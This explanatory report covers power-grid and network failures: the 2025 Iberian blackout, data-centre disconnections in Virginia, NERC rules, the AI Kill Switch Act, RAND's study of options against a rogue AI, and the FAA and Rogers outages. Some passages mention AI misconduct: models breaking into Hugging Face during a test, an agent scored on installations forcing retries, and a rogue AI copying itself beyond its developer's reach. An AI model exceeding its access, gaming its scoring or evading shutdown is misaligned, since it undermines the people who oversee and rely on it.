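The procedure called for stronger connections and smaller flows between regions. Red Eléctrica reconnected 400 kV lines that had been out of use, ten by Bialek's count. It also cut scheduled exports to France from 2,300 MW to 1,500 MW and later to 1,000 MW, and exports to Portugal from 2,545 MW to 2,000 MW. The two companies set the direct-current link between Spain and France to a constant export of 1,000 MW.

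Each reconnected line took some of the load off its neighbours. In the earlier example, connecting an identical line beside the one carrying 900 MW leaves 450 MW on each. The two lines deliver the same total power to customers, but together they supply about 52 Mvar to the grid, whereas the single line took 75 Mvar from it.

The cut in exports had two side effects on voltage. Red Eléctrica obtained most of the reduction from solar plants in the south because they made the cheapest offers in a market that treated the whole country as a single point. This reduced both the flow on long lines across Spain and the reactive power that those plants absorbed.

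| Action | Purpose | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect 400 kV lines | Damp the oscillations | Lower load on each line, higher voltage |
| Cut exports | Damp the oscillations | Lower line loads and less absorption by solar plants |
| Disconnect shunt reactors | Raise voltage during the oscillations | Less equipment absorbing reactive power afterwards |
| Fix the direct-current link at 1,000 MW | Damp the oscillations | Exports continued when Spain was short of power |
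| Shed load | Stop the fall in frequency | Higher voltage during the collapse |

The measures damped the oscillations. An AI controller scored only on damping would have scored well at 12:22, and adding a check of voltage limits would not have changed that, because the voltage was still within the permitted range. To detect the remaining risk, the controller would also have needed to calculate how much reactive power the remaining equipment could absorb, and how quickly, if the voltage rose again. Operators lacked an adequate live measure of this margin, and the panel later recommended one.

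Red Eléctrica chose a gas-fired power station in Andalusia to provide more voltage control, but the station needed 90 minutes to start and could not be ready before 14:00. Staff were also reconnecting shunt reactors, but only about 58 percent of the country's shunt reactor capacity was in service by 12:32.

### Generators that disconnected on high voltage

By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages were below 420 kV. During the next 57 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW and so absorbed less reactive power. Red Eléctrica attributed some of the reduction to scheduled changes. Plants with inverters can follow a new schedule within seconds, which suits the electricity market but gives slower equipment no time to adjust the voltage.

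Smaller plants made the rise in voltage worse. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, summarizing the final report, reports that 208 MW from small wind and solar units was lost for unknown reasons and that the net demand of local networks rose by about 317 MW. Part of that increase came from rooftop solar panels that disconnected when the voltage rose, so the houses drew power from the grid instead. Neither grid operators nor local network companies could see or control most of these panels.

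| Time | What disconnected | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Small wind and solar units, mostly unmonitored | About 525 MW, which may include some extra demand |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada serving wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces | 928 MW |

The transformer near Granada had been absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. When it tripped, the voltage on the 400 kV grid there rose from about 418 to 424 kV, both because the grid lost that absorption and because the lines carrying the plants' output north were less heavily loaded. The higher voltage caused protection systems to disconnect more generators, which raised the voltage again.

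Yet 418 kV was well within the Spanish limit. The protection that disconnected the transformer responded to the voltage on its other side, which is nominally 220 kV. Red Eléctrica inferred that the transformer was still adjusted for the low voltages of the oscillations. Such a transformer has taps that change the ratio between its two voltages, but they move only after a delay, to avoid needless wear. For example, the taps might be set to give 220 kV when the grid dips to 380 kV. If the grid then rises to 418 kV before they move, the other side reaches 242 kV, 10 percent above normal.

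By 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal were falling out of step with the rest of Europe, and frequency was dropping because so much generation had disconnected. At 49.5 Hz, automatic devices disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at storage plants, and later steps cut off industrial and other customers. In 2006, load shedding stopped frequency from falling further in western Europe. In 2025 it also reduced the load on lines that already had too much reactive power, so voltages climbed further and generators continued to disconnect. The panel found that the automatic schemes worked as designed, but they had been designed for a shortage of generation, not a cascade driven by high voltage.

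The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France had opened by 12:33:21, which protected the grids on the other side. The direct-current link continued to send 1,000 MW to France, because the operators had fixed its output to damp the oscillations. At 12:33:23, voltage at one substation exceeded 480 kV. The link stopped a second later, as the Spanish grid collapsed.

The collapse came 27 seconds after the trip near Granada. The panel's simulations indicated that more spare capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Much higher inertia would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of the European grid.

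### The dispute over responsibility

Spain's government put much of the blame on the grid operator, Red Eléctrica. According to 2LT (2025), energy minister Sara Aagesen said the operator had scheduled enough thermal power stations for the early hours but not for the middle of the day. *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout* (Giorgi, 2025) reports that the government also faulted power stations that failed to control voltage and plants that disconnected too early.

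In *The SO presents its report* (2025), Red Eléctrica answered that it had planned correctly on the assumption that every power station would meet its legal obligations. It said the stations in the south and centre absorbed far less reactive power than they should have. The panel's findings partly support this. Several large generators reached the required level less than 75 percent of the time. But the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, and a company paid no penalty if its plant fell short.

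The government and Red Eléctrica may both be right. Ten stations might have been enough if all had performed fully, but might have left too little margin for a day when one was missing and others underperformed. Large voltage swings on 22 and 24 April had given some warning that the margin might be thin.

Aelec, the association of Spain's large utilities, rejected the accusation against its members, arguing that their plants had followed the rules and that Red Eléctrica was responsible for controlling the grid's voltage. On this view, a plant that disconnects at a dangerous voltage is responding to Red Eléctrica's failure to control it.

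Whether the plants disconnected too early depends partly on small differences between voltage readings. Red Eléctrica says that grid voltages were within limits at the time of the first Badajoz trips. Gouverneur reports that the last control-room readings at one substation were between 429.9 and 434.0 kV. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* cites a reading of 435.4 kV, just above the limit, from a faster instrument, but the panel warned that the loss of generation could already have affected that reading. The panel found that many plants had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Some disconnected without any delay to let a brief voltage rise pass.

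Red Eléctrica also argued that the event went far beyond the N-1 rule, and it listed failures up to "N-12". This count makes the blackout look more like bad luck than it was. Twelve unrelated losses within half an hour would be extraordinarily unlikely, but most of the generators on the list disconnected because of the same rise in voltage, which made each further loss more likely.

The dispute also covered the rules. Red Eléctrica had proposed that renewable plants regulate voltage, but it was still waiting for approval. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) called this a potential lesson on the danger of slow governance. Capable equipment had therefore gone unused, and neither a control-room operator nor a plant owner could have fixed that on the day.

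None of the main accounts is fully independent. Aagesen, whose ministry was responsible for energy policy, chaired the government's committee. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists staff from Red Eléctrica and from CNMC, the Spanish regulator, among the members of the European panel, but nobody from a generating company. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led the panel, which did not assign legal responsibility. The panel had difficulty getting good data from several Spanish network and generating companies.

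In April 2026 CNMC opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica over alleged "very serious" infringements and against power companies over alleged "serious" ones, according to Bialek. CNMC is in an awkward position because Red Eléctrica had been waiting for CNMC's approval.

### Mobile networks on batteries

Most home routers have no battery, so home internet connections failed when the electricity went out, even where the local exchange still had power. Mobile networks lasted longer because many base stations have batteries. According to the mobile industry association GSMA, the number of people in Spain without mobile service rose sharply within 30 minutes as small sites with little or no backup went down. After two hours, about 12 percent of users on the worst-affected operator had no service.

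The losses then slowed, probably because the larger sites had batteries for four to six hours. A last wave of sites failed late in the evening as those batteries ran out. Service returned in roughly the same order as electricity, and disruption lasted longer in parts of Andalusia and Galicia.

Portuguese operators tried to make their batteries last and keep basic service going for longer by switching off 5G equipment in stages, reducing transmission power where traffic was light, and giving priority to calls and texts. GSMA's *From Vulnerability to Resilience* notes that some 5G radios use two to three times as much power as simpler 4G equipment. These measures lowered speeds and cut some network capacity just as the blackout led people to use their phones more than usual.

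The loss of communications slowed the return of electricity. The panel found that voice systems failed at local network companies and generators but kept working at the main grid operators. Crews restarting a grid need to agree when each power station will start and how much demand to reconnect, because a small isolated section can collapse if generation and demand do not match.

Several other problems caused delays. Some power stations failed to start without outside electricity, and rooftop solar panels that nobody could control disturbed the small sections of the grid already running. Attempts to restart Galicia, Andalusia and several other areas from within failed, so operators re-energised them from neighbouring zones. Portugal's grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's transmission grid at about 04:00. The panel did not separate the hours lost to poor communications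 from those lost to other causes. It recommended at least 24 hours of backup for voice links and remote measurements, independent of public networks. An AI agent assisting with a restart would need the same links and, like the operators, could not have monitored the rooftop panels.

### Two models of power and communications failing together

Mobile networks failed because they lost power, and the failure of some voice links then delayed the return of power. In theory, a loop like this could destroy both networks. Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues explored this possibility in *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (2010), using the Italian blackout of 2003 as their example.

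The model has two networks of linked nodes. Each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node fails if its partner fails or if the node itself is cut off from the largest connected group in its own network. The calculation removes some nodes from the first network, then their partners in the second, then every node now cut off from the largest group. It repeats these steps until no more nodes fail.

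For two random networks of the same kind, the share of nodes that survives, S, satisfies

S = p × (1 − e^(−kS))²

where p is the share left after the initial damage and k is the average number of links per node. For a single network, the term in brackets is not squared. The square appears because a node has to be connected to the main group in both networks at once.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a large connected group, which shrinks gradually, until 75 percent of its nodes have been removed. The coupled pair collapses after a loss of about 39 percent. At that threshold, the surviving share drops from about 31 percent to zero, so complete failure may come with little warning.

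The collapse in Iberia did not follow this pattern. It took only 27 seconds, while many base stations ran on batteries for hours, so failing communications cannot explain the loss of the grid. The Spanish grid also did not fail because it broke into disconnected pieces, at least in the early stages. Its operators had just added connections, which can only help in Buldyrev's model but in this case contributed to the rise in voltage. The restart fits the theory better, because the loss of power disabled some of the communications needed to restore it. Even then, batteries delayed the failures and the main control rooms kept their own systems.

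In 2017 Mert Korkali and colleagues reached a different result in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence*. Their model calculates how power moves to other lines when one fails, and trips the lines that become overloaded. A control centre can use communications to detect the overload and reduce generation and demand before it spreads. The researchers compared three versions of the coupled system with a model like Buldyrev's. More coupling made the grid less vulnerable in all but the most extreme version.

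The results differ because connections between the networks can only spread failures in Buldyrev's model, while in Korkali's they also carry the measurements and commands that stop a cascade. Whether connecting the networks helps therefore depends on how often a loss of power disables communications, and on what the grid can still do without them. Batteries limit the damage to communications when power fails, and local automatic controls limit the damage to the grid when communications fail.

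Several of the panel's recommendations fit Korkali's result. Operators with live data on reactive power and small solar plants would have had a better chance of seeing the danger, and automatic control of reactors could have responded faster than staff. But Korkali's power-flow calculation assumes voltage stays constant, a common simplification that makes large simulations faster. It can show an overloaded line tripping, as in Germany in 2006, but it cannot reproduce the Spanish cascade. An AI agent trained or tested only on such a model could learn to relieve overloads without encountering the voltage rise its actions might cause.

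## Data centres that disconnect together, and plans to cut them off

In Spain, generators disconnected to protect themselves and pushed the voltage higher. Large electricity users can do the same. On the evening of 10 July 2024, data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power after a series of brief faults on one line, removing about 1,500 MW of demand from the grid. Some data centres train AI, but conventional protection, not AI, triggered the switch.

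### Six faults in 82 seconds

The incident began at about 19:00, when a lightning arrester (a device that diverts surges into the ground) failed on a 230 kV line and caused a permanent short circuit, according to NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Relays disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Automatic equipment then reconnected it, which is normal practice because most faults on overhead lines disappear once the current stops. This fault persisted, so each attempt to reconnect the line caused another fault. The equipment tried three times at each end, and only the first attempts at the two ends coincided.

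| Fault | Seconds after the first | Length of the voltage dip (milliseconds) | Dips within the past minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Each dip cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal, and all six together lasted about a third of a second. The relays cleared every fault correctly. The data centres' own controls, not utility equipment, disconnected them from the grid.

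A data centre has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which takes over the moment the grid voltage drops. Most types use batteries and return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Another type uses a spinning flywheel to carry the load until a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to switch the load back to the grid by hand.

Many sites also had a counter that moved them to backup power after a set number of dips, typically three in one minute, and kept them there until someone reconnected them manually. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this "3 strikes you're out". The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

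The counter makes sense for the owner of a single site. UPS batteries last only long enough to cover a short disturbance or start a generator, and repeated transfers run them down. Three dips in a minute suggest that the supply is unreliable. The counter cannot detect whether the grid company has isolated the fault for good, so having a person switch the site back to grid power is the cautious choice.

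If the line had tried to reclose only once, a counter set to three would have reached only two. But a single attempt would leave a line out of service after a temporary fault that took a little longer to clear. Either setting could be reasonable. NERC attributed most of the loss to how the reclosing sequence and the counters interacted.

Frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above nominal because the lines were suddenly carrying less power. Operators lowered it by disconnecting shunt capacitors, which supply reactive power. NERC did not consider either rise dangerous, but it warned that grid planners had traditionally prepared for the sudden loss of large generators and not for a loss of demand on this scale, and that demand returning all at once could cause a second disturbance.

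### A sensible step taken by everyone at once

Suppose 100 data centres each draw 30 MW, and each has a 2 percent chance of switching to backup during a given fault. On average, a fault removes 60 MW. If the sites react independently, fewer than one fault in 200 removes more than 180 MW. If they all have the same settings and experience the same voltage dip, either all switch or none do. The average is still 60 MW, but one fault in 50 removes 3,000 MW.

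For n sites of size s, each with probability p of switching, the standard deviation of the loss is s × √(np(1 − p)) when they react independently and s × n × √(p(1 − p)) when they react together. In the example, it rises from 42 to 420 MW. An owner who studies one site finds the same 2 percent risk in both cases, so only someone who adds up the sites and knows their settings can see the danger.

Computing sites had been disconnecting unexpectedly from both the eastern and Texas grids since 2022, and planning studies had not predicted the losses, according to NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026). The N-1 rule would not help if planners considered the loss of a line but left out the customers who disconnect when it fails.

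Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus without coordinating them with one another or with the grid, though no individual setting was wrong. Protection engineers normally stagger their devices so that the one nearest a fault acts first.

AI agents could also make data centres disconnect together, and this risk would be harder to detect. Engineers can compare the trip settings of two relays to see whether they would respond alike. If a hundred sites use copies of one AI model to manage their power, engineers may have no written setting to check that would show the sites would all react to a voltage dip in the same way.

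### Larger losses and NERC's response

About 1,500 MW of demand disconnected from the same part of the grid on 17 February 2025. PJM, the company that operates the grid in Virginia and 12 other states, described a much larger event at 07:56 on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took a 230 kV line out of service, and data centres drawing 2,970 MW switched to backup power. The voltage then rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a net loss of nearly 4 percent. Operators lowered the output of power stations and used reactive equipment to bring the voltage down. They brought the imbalance between supply and demand back within its limit in nine minutes.

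The second wave makes this more worrying than the 2024 event, because it means that some disconnections could cause more, much as in Iberia. The preliminary account describes only one fault, so a counter that disconnects a data centre after three voltage dips probably does not explain the first wave, and removing such counters may not be enough. PJM's Emanuel Bernabeu said the data centres were too sensitive to voltage and were disconnecting too early.

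By then NERC had issued its third-ever Level 3 alert, the highest level. It acted because large users were disconnecting and causing power to oscillate within seconds, leaving "little or no room for real-time responses", according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), published on 4 May, sets out seven actions for grid companies.

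| Subject | What NERC wants grid companies to do |
|---|---|
| Data and models | Collect each site's UPS and protection settings, ramp rates and reconnection times |
| Studies | Calculate what happens when many sites leave together, and add this to the list of possible losses |
| Changes | Repeat studies when a site grows, alters its settings or changes use, for example from crypto mining to AI training |
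| Commissioning | Test new sites, where possible with voltage 10 percent above and below normal and the computers running |
| Protection | Prevent ordinary faults from interrupting supply, and help owners keep their sites connected |
| Recording | Install instruments that capture how a site behaves during a disturbance |
| Communication | Set up direct contact with sites and give them instructions in an emergency |

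These actions address the missing calculation directly, but they are not mandatory, and NERC cannot penalise companies for not taking them. Companies did have to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and report on their progress by 3 August. The data centres were not subject to NERC's standards.

MRO's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* says that an earlier alert, in September 2025, had found poor models and little recorded data on how large users behave. NERC planned to send a summary of the August 2026 responses within 30 days to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission. NERC does not appear to have published the results. They would be limited evidence anyway, because the draft questionnaire did not ask for measurements and mostly asked whether companies already followed each practice or planned to, and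 by which year.

FERC ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of 2026, and both NERC and PJM sent proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first set was not due to cover ride-through, the ability to stay connected during a disturbance, and PJM expected a NERC standard for it in 2027. PJM (2026) therefore proposed its own ride-through rules for computing sites of 50 MW or more, to take effect on 16 January 2027. PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such sites, which would have at least a year to comply. Limits on how fast demand may rise or fall are still to come.

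Since August 2026, Texas has required large electricity users to stay connected through grid disturbances. If a site's settings are uncertain, the state's grid operator, ERCOT, tells planners to assume that the site disconnects when voltage stays below 75 percent for 20 milliseconds and does not reconnect. Under that assumption, all of the affected demand in Virginia would have disconnected at the first voltage dip, but most of the lasting loss came at the third. POWER Magazine presents this as a reason for owners to document what their equipment can actually do. Savalia, who writes from inside the industry, wants it to help set the rules, but he concedes that some existing equipment cannot comply and that some changes will take years.

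### Cutting off large users on purpose

Texas also wants to be able to disconnect these sites deliberately. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, mainly concerns users of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 31 December 2025 need equipment that lets the grid company cut their demand when ERCOT orders load shedding. In an energy emergency, ERCOT can require sites with substantial backup generation, after notice, to run it or reduce their demand. The law also provides for a service in which large users compete to be paid for reducing demand before an expected emergency.

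Cutting off data centres before households is reasonable, because a data centre with working generators may lose little when it leaves the grid, while a household loses the use of everything that runs on electricity. Critical industrial users receive separate treatment under the law.

A planned cut has the same physical effect as an accidental one. Suppose the Texas grid, which is largely separate from other grids, has 60,000 MW of generating capacity running, with an inertia constant of 4 seconds, and someone disconnects 3,000 MW of demand at once. If supply and demand were in balance before the cut, frequency would begin to rise at about 0.4 Hz a second (60 × 0.05 / 8). On a grid ten times larger, the same cut would make frequency rise a tenth as fast.

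Dividing the cut into steps avoids most of this. If power stations can reduce their output by 150 MW a minute, operators could disconnect 300 MW every two minutes. The whole cut would take 18 minutes, and the surplus would never exceed 300 MW. No step should be larger than the biggest sudden loss of demand the grid can survive, and that limit has to allow for other sites disconnecting in response, as they did in July 2026.

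A limit based on frequency alone is not enough, because many data centres stand close together. Operators would also have to check local voltage before each step of the disconnection and have equipment ready to absorb reactive power. The same limits should apply when the sites reconnect.

The right speed depends on the reason for the cut. If a 3,000 MW power station has just failed, immediately disconnecting 3,000 MW of demand restores the balance, and waiting 18 minutes could cause a blackout. If the purpose is to stop an AI system while the grid is running normally, there is no shortage to offset, so the whole cut becomes surplus generation. Using the same rule for both cases would therefore be dangerous.

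PJM proposed letting large users connect without bringing matching power supplies if they agreed to reduce demand before emergencies. In October 2026 FERC approved PJM's registry of large users but rejected this proposal, partly because it would "intrude on state jurisdiction over retail rates", according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

### Stopping the software instead

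Disconnecting a data centre from the grid does not stop its computers. In Virginia, the sites switched to backup power so that they could keep working. An AI system there could have run until the fuel ran out. Many AI systems also run in several data centres at once.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut down the software, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other senior officials, could order a developer to do so if a system could cause catastrophic harm. POLITICO's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents. The bill followed OpenAI's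 disclosure that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and was unrelated to the Virginia power event of 22 July.

Stopping software can also disturb the grid. If idle servers use 30 percent of their full power, stopping the work on 1,000 MW of busy servers removes 700 MW of demand without anyone opening a circuit breaker. If officials can order a system slowed as well as stopped, the developer could reduce its work in steps. An order to halt immediately would leave no time for this, so the officials giving it would need to know where the system was running and warn the grid operators.

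Shutting down a model would also affect its customers, and TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises concerns about businesses that depend on these models. A utility that used one to dispatch batteries would need a conventional replacement ready, or the shutdown would have side effects on its own grid.

### RAND's assessment of the extreme options

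A developer can shut down only the copies of an AI system that it controls. Vox explains that if a dangerous system had copied itself to other computers, stopping it might mean shutting down much of the internet. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examines three responses to an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens catastrophe: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. A single country could in principle use any of the three quickly.

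*No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (Deep News, 2025) reports that RAND assessed a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, an internet shutdown and an AI sent to fight another AI, and found that none was reliable and each could cause catastrophic collateral damage. An electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth can damage electronics and power equipment over a very large area, not just the computers running the AI. It could also disable the grid and communications that people needed to recover. An internet shutdown would leave the AI's computers intact and possibly still running, while cutting links that hospitals, payment systems and some utilities depend on. In Iberia, the failure of voice links was enough to slow the restart of the grid. An AI sent to fight another AI would have to act on other people's machines and could cause damage there.

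The argument for preparing ways to stop AI systems is that officials will otherwise have to improvise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need in the exercise was to establish who or what was responsible. Without a way to stop only one system while they worked this out, officials might wait too long or choose a far more destructive response. The incidents of 2026 also make loss of control over an AI system hard to dismiss as imaginary.

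However, any central system for disconnecting data centres could also cause an outage. A mistaken order or someone with a stolen password could remove as much demand as the fault of July 2026 did. Officials could also misuse the system against a company or its customers. And it might fail in the case its supporters fear most, in which the AI has already moved beyond the developer's reach.

These objections are stronger against some measures than others. Cutting demand in steps during a power shortage is clearly useful, and grid operators already know how to test it. A software stop is worth having for systems that their developer still controls, provided that it can slow the system gradually and that utilities can work without that system. The case for the global measures is much weaker, because they would certainly do enormous damage and might not stop the AI.

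## Routine network changes that stopped flights and emergency calls

A deliberate internet shutdown would cut off many services that nobody meant to disrupt, and routine maintenance on a single network has already done this by accident. On 13 November 2026, a contractor switched on a new device at a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon afterwards, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide.

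The contractor, L3Harris, operates the network that carries radar data and controllers' radio calls between remote sites and control centres. It was replacing copper lines with fibre. *Why does the FAA still rely on copper communications lines?*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that the old lines reserve a time slot for each channel while the new ones send data in packets, so the equipment at the ends has to change too. By May 2026 the FAA had replaced 2,560 of the 5,170 copper lines on its list. Old and new equipment have to work together until it replaces the rest, which it expects to do by December 2028.

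### The flood of 13 November

The trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. According to MeriTalk, the FAA said its network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, which made older equipment unstable. The instability affected 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and several facilities that handle planes near airports. The FAA traced the traffic to El Dorado and to a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, where L3Harris had replaced equipment about three weeks earlier. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the work in Arkansas appeared to have triggered the problem in Texas.

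Modern network equipment would normally handle a thousand attempts every four to five seconds, or 200 to 250 a second, easily. But the routers that had to process them were 25 years old, according to The Korea Times' *FAA halts installation of routers that led to ground stop* (2026). Controllers reported intermittent signals on both their primary and backup lines. A backup line protects against a cut cable but does little when excess traffic reaches both lines.

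Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that some of the FAA's radio frequencies and radar feeds kept working, and that controllers landed the roughly 3,500 aircraft already in the air. The FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* says the agency halted departures "out of an abundance of caution".

Two measures restored the network. L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and Amarillo, and technicians stopped the devices there from broadcasting, which means sending a message to many recipients at once. As a precaution, they also disabled broadcasting on about 60 similar devices elsewhere. Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m. The FAA later switched off the new devices and went back to the old routers.

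Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, 9,082 of them by major airlines. The FAA says the ground stop did not directly cause all of these, and the tracking site FlightAware counted 9,132 cancellations. The FAA accepted this disruption knowingly, because planes can wait safely at the gate. Waiting is not safe for someone who needs an ambulance during a network outage.

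Officials found no sign of a cyberattack. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said there was no evidence of any AI-related problem, according to Berger and Rose (2026), in *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*. People had suspected AI because, three days before the ground stop, the FAA had announced it was extending an AI planning tool called SMART to all 22 centres. The tool helps schedule traffic and does not carry communications, according to Judge (2026), in *‘Telecommunication Outage’ Leads FAA To Issue Emergency Nationwide Ground Stop*. SMART's maker denied any connection. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin added to the speculation by repeating an unnamed contact's belief that superintelligence might have caused several outages that month. According to International Business Times UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, neither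 officials nor the companies involved have reported any evidence for this.

### Who blames what

By early December the organisations involved had given four explanations.

Bedford told a House committee that a technician had tried and failed to install the device on 21 October. When the technician returned on 13 November, a flaw in the fibre line was still interfering with the configuration. "He ultimately forced it through," Bedford said, and this set off a flood on a backup copper line (Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026)). He also said that the episode had exposed a design flaw and that the FAA had since taken steps to address it.

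L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by the recent change from copper to fibre. It said years of testing had not revealed the problem, and it asked a router manufacturer to modify its software. A day after Bedford's testimony, Duffy told senators that the equipment was sound. He said that L3Harris had configured the device and placed it in the network in a way that sent data in a loop, and that nobody was monitoring the network adequately (ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026)).

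Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) owns Juniper, which made the new device. HPE said the device was a converter between old circuits and packet networks, not a router, and had worked exactly as L3Harris configured it. According to AVweb's *L3Harris Says It Has Identified Cause of Nationwide FAA Outage*, HPE's chief executive said L3Harris had switched on a feature the device did not need, multicasting, which copies messages to a group of recipients. Burke (2026) reports in *L3Harris Technologies* that HPE also said it does not make the router that needs new software.

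These accounts are more compatible than the dispute suggests. An unnecessary feature on one device could have produced messages that another company's router handled badly, and a faulty line could have brought the two into contact in a way that no test had covered. Each organisation blames a part of this chain that another was responsible for, though Duffy conceded that the FAA should have supervised its contractor better. He has asked the department's inspector general to investigate, and he and L3Harris disagree about whether the company has handed over the network logs (MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*). The exact cause will remain uncertain until someone independent has read those logs.

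The failed attempt in October matters whichever account is right. A device's failure to accept its configuration is a warning sign, but a technician with a job to finish may treat it as an obstacle. An AI agent scored on completed installations would have the same incentive and could retry far more often.

### How a loop turns a few messages into a flood

In an ordinary overload, customers' devices resend messages that failed. In the loop that Duffy described, the network's own equipment keeps the messages going.

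Suppose that each message in the network produces, on average, r copies of itself in the next second, and that a new messages enter every second. If N messages are circulating now, the number a second later is

r × N + a

The total keeps growing unless r is below 1, in which case old messages die out and the total settles at a / (1 − r).

| Copies per message (r) | Messages circulating, with 20 new ones a second |
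|---|---|
| 0.5 | settles at 40 |
| 0.9 | settles at 200 |
| 0.99 | settles at 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,200 after a minute, still rising |
| 1.1 | about 61,000 after a minute, still rising |

A network appears healthy when each message triggers an average of 0.9 copies (r = 0.9). If a change raises r by 0.2, to 1.1, the network carries 300 times as much traffic within a minute. The person making the change sees only one new device that sends a few messages. That device alone doesn't reveal the rise in r, which depends on how all the other equipment responds.

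The model also shows why it made sense for the FAA's technicians to take both measures. Blocking a site stops its new messages, but if r is 1 or more, the messages already in the loop keep circulating. Disabling the broadcasting function lowers r. The FAA has not published the data needed to calculate r for its network, so the figures here are only illustrative.

### Rogers loses the network it needed for the repair

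On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, made a change without any involvement of AI that flooded the company's network. More than 12 million customers lost service, and the outage lasted about 26 hours. The Canadian regulator, the CRTC, commissioned an independent review from the consultancy Xona Partners, published as *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability Following the 8 July 2022 Outage* (2024).

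Rogers was upgrading its core network, which carried all its traffic, in seven phases. During the sixth, staff removed a filter from the distribution routers, which connect the core to the rest of the network. The filter had limited how many routes those routers passed on. Without it, the routers sent the core far more routing information than it could process, and the core routers crashed within minutes. Rogers had not set an overload limit on the core routers. Mobile and fixed services shared the core, so they failed together.

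Engineers usually fix a router by logging in to it over a management network. At Rogers, this network depended on the core that had just crashed. Staff could not reach the equipment remotely or read its error logs, and they had trouble talking to one another because they used Rogers phones and internet connections. The company had to send out SIM cards from its competitors. Rogers took about 14 hours to identify the cause, which was a change its own staff had made that morning.

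L3Harris could still block two sites remotely, and flights resumed in less than five hours. The networks are too different for a strict comparison, but the ability to reach the faulty equipment probably accounts for much of the gap in recovery time.

Facebook had the same problem in October 2021. A maintenance command disconnected the company's data centres from one another, and the tools its engineers would have used for the repair also stopped working. An automatic check was supposed to block dangerous commands, but a bug let this one through. Engineers had to go to the data centres in person, and the company's services were down for about six hours.

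An AI agent that manages a network remotely is even more exposed. If it relies on the same network it is changing to receive measurements and send commands, a single mistake removes its ability to see the damage or undo it. A separate management network solves this, and Rogers has since built one. Some routers already offer a cheaper safeguard called a timed change, in which the router returns to its old settings unless someone confirms the new ones within, say, ten minutes. An agent that has cut itself off can't confirm the new settings, so the router restores the old ones. At Rogers this might have restored the filter, though staff might still have had to restart the crashed routers.

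### Emergency calls and payments in Canada

The Rogers failure stopped Interac, Canada's debit payment system, which relied on Rogers for its connections. Shops could not take debit cards, and people could not send money through Interac's transfer service, even if they used a different phone company. A backup connection from another provider does little for a business if its payment service has no backup.

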